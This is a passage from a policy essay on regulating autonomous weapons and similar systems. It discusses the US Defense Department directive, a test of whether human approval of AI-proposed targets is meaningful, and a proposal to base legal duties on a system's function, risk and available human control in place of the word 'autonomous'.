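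American policy has a stronger condition. The U.S. Department of Defense treats a weapon that suggests targets as semi-autonomous only if "operator control is retained over the decision to select individual targets" and specific groups. An investigator could ask whether an officer with fifteen seconds and a small image had that control. The directive does not define control, so the company could argue that the officer did. But it would gain less by winning, because a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review but still subject to most of the other duties. The directive also calls for purchasing rules that make officials document, before development and again before fielding, why a weapon does not need the review, so someone would have to state in writing that the officer really chooses the targets.

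In the SCHUFA ruling, the court considered how strongly a lender relied on a score, which suggests a better test. Under a similar weapons rule, approval could count as human intervention only if the person had enough information, time and authority to refuse, and the system could not proceed without it. The state using the weapon would have to prove this from its records, including how often officers rejected false targets inserted as a check. Forty approvals out of forty would not be enough on their own to fail the test, because all forty targets might have been sound. But the approvals would probably fail if the officer had only fifteen seconds with a small image. The forty strikes would then count as autonomous, and the maker who designed the screen and the commander who set the pace would have to explain them along with the officer.

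This wording makes a weapon's category depend on conditions that can change within an hour, a problem that a capability test avoids. A state could reduce the problem by testing how many targets an officer can properly assess and building that limit into the software before fielding it. The software would then stop proposing targets once the officer fell behind.

### Regulating without the word

SAE International already avoids "autonomous", and the Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy. A legislature could go further by removing "autonomy" from its rules and basing duties on what a system does, what harm it could cause and what control people have over it.

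| System | Function | Main risk | Available control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Shoots at fast incoming objects | Hitting a friendly aircraft | A few seconds to stop it |
| Harpy | Finds and destroys radars | Killing civilians near a radar | Limits on area and time, set before launch |
| Targeting program | Proposes strikes | Many wrong strikes in a short time | Refusing a proposal |
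| Level 3 car | Drives on motorways | A crash at high speed | Taking over after a warning |
| Coding agent | Changes live systems | Losing data or halting a service | Interrupting it or restoring a backup |

This table is more useful than the first one for deciding what people should do. The gun and the Harpy had identical rows in the first table, although a crew can stop the gun and may be unable to stop the drone. The targeting program, which the Geneva text leaves out, would come with duties that suit its risk. Nobody would need to decide whether a drone understands an order, and the rule would no longer use a word that suggests the machine governs itself.

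But most of the scope questions come up again in different forms. The company with the forty targets would argue that its software "proposes strikes" but does not "select targets", which repeats the dispute over what counts as selection. If officials assess its missile alone, it poses little risk of choosing the wrong vehicle, so they would still have to decide whether to assess the device or the network. Somebody must also estimate the risk, and if the maker does it, it could understate the risk to avoid duties, much as a carmaker can choose a lower level.

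"Available control" is just as open to dispute. The June 2026 presidential memorandum that ordered an update to the American directive requires AI systems to be controllable, which CSIS explains as being able to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action. The Harpy's crew may learn that the drone hit the wrong radar and set tighter limits for the next launch, but they may have had no way to correct the first strike. A rule would need to specify whether correction afterwards is enough. The gun's off switch again raises the question of capability and use, because the design always makes it available but it may be useless when a missile is three seconds away.

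Some rules also need a sharp boundary. A motorist must know when it becomes lawful to look away from the road, and a scale of risk cannot establish that moment. The legislature can still draw the boundary without the word "autonomous" by asking whether the system is doing all the driving and whether the law requires anyone to monitor it. Removing the word is worthwhile where a plain description like this can replace it.

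In Geneva, the experts' mandate refers to lethal autonomous weapons by name, so negotiators cannot easily drop the word "autonomous". Paragraph 25 nearly does without it, using it only in the name of the weapons. The paragraph's test is what a system can do and whether a human intervenes. Governments argued over that test until the last day of the talks.
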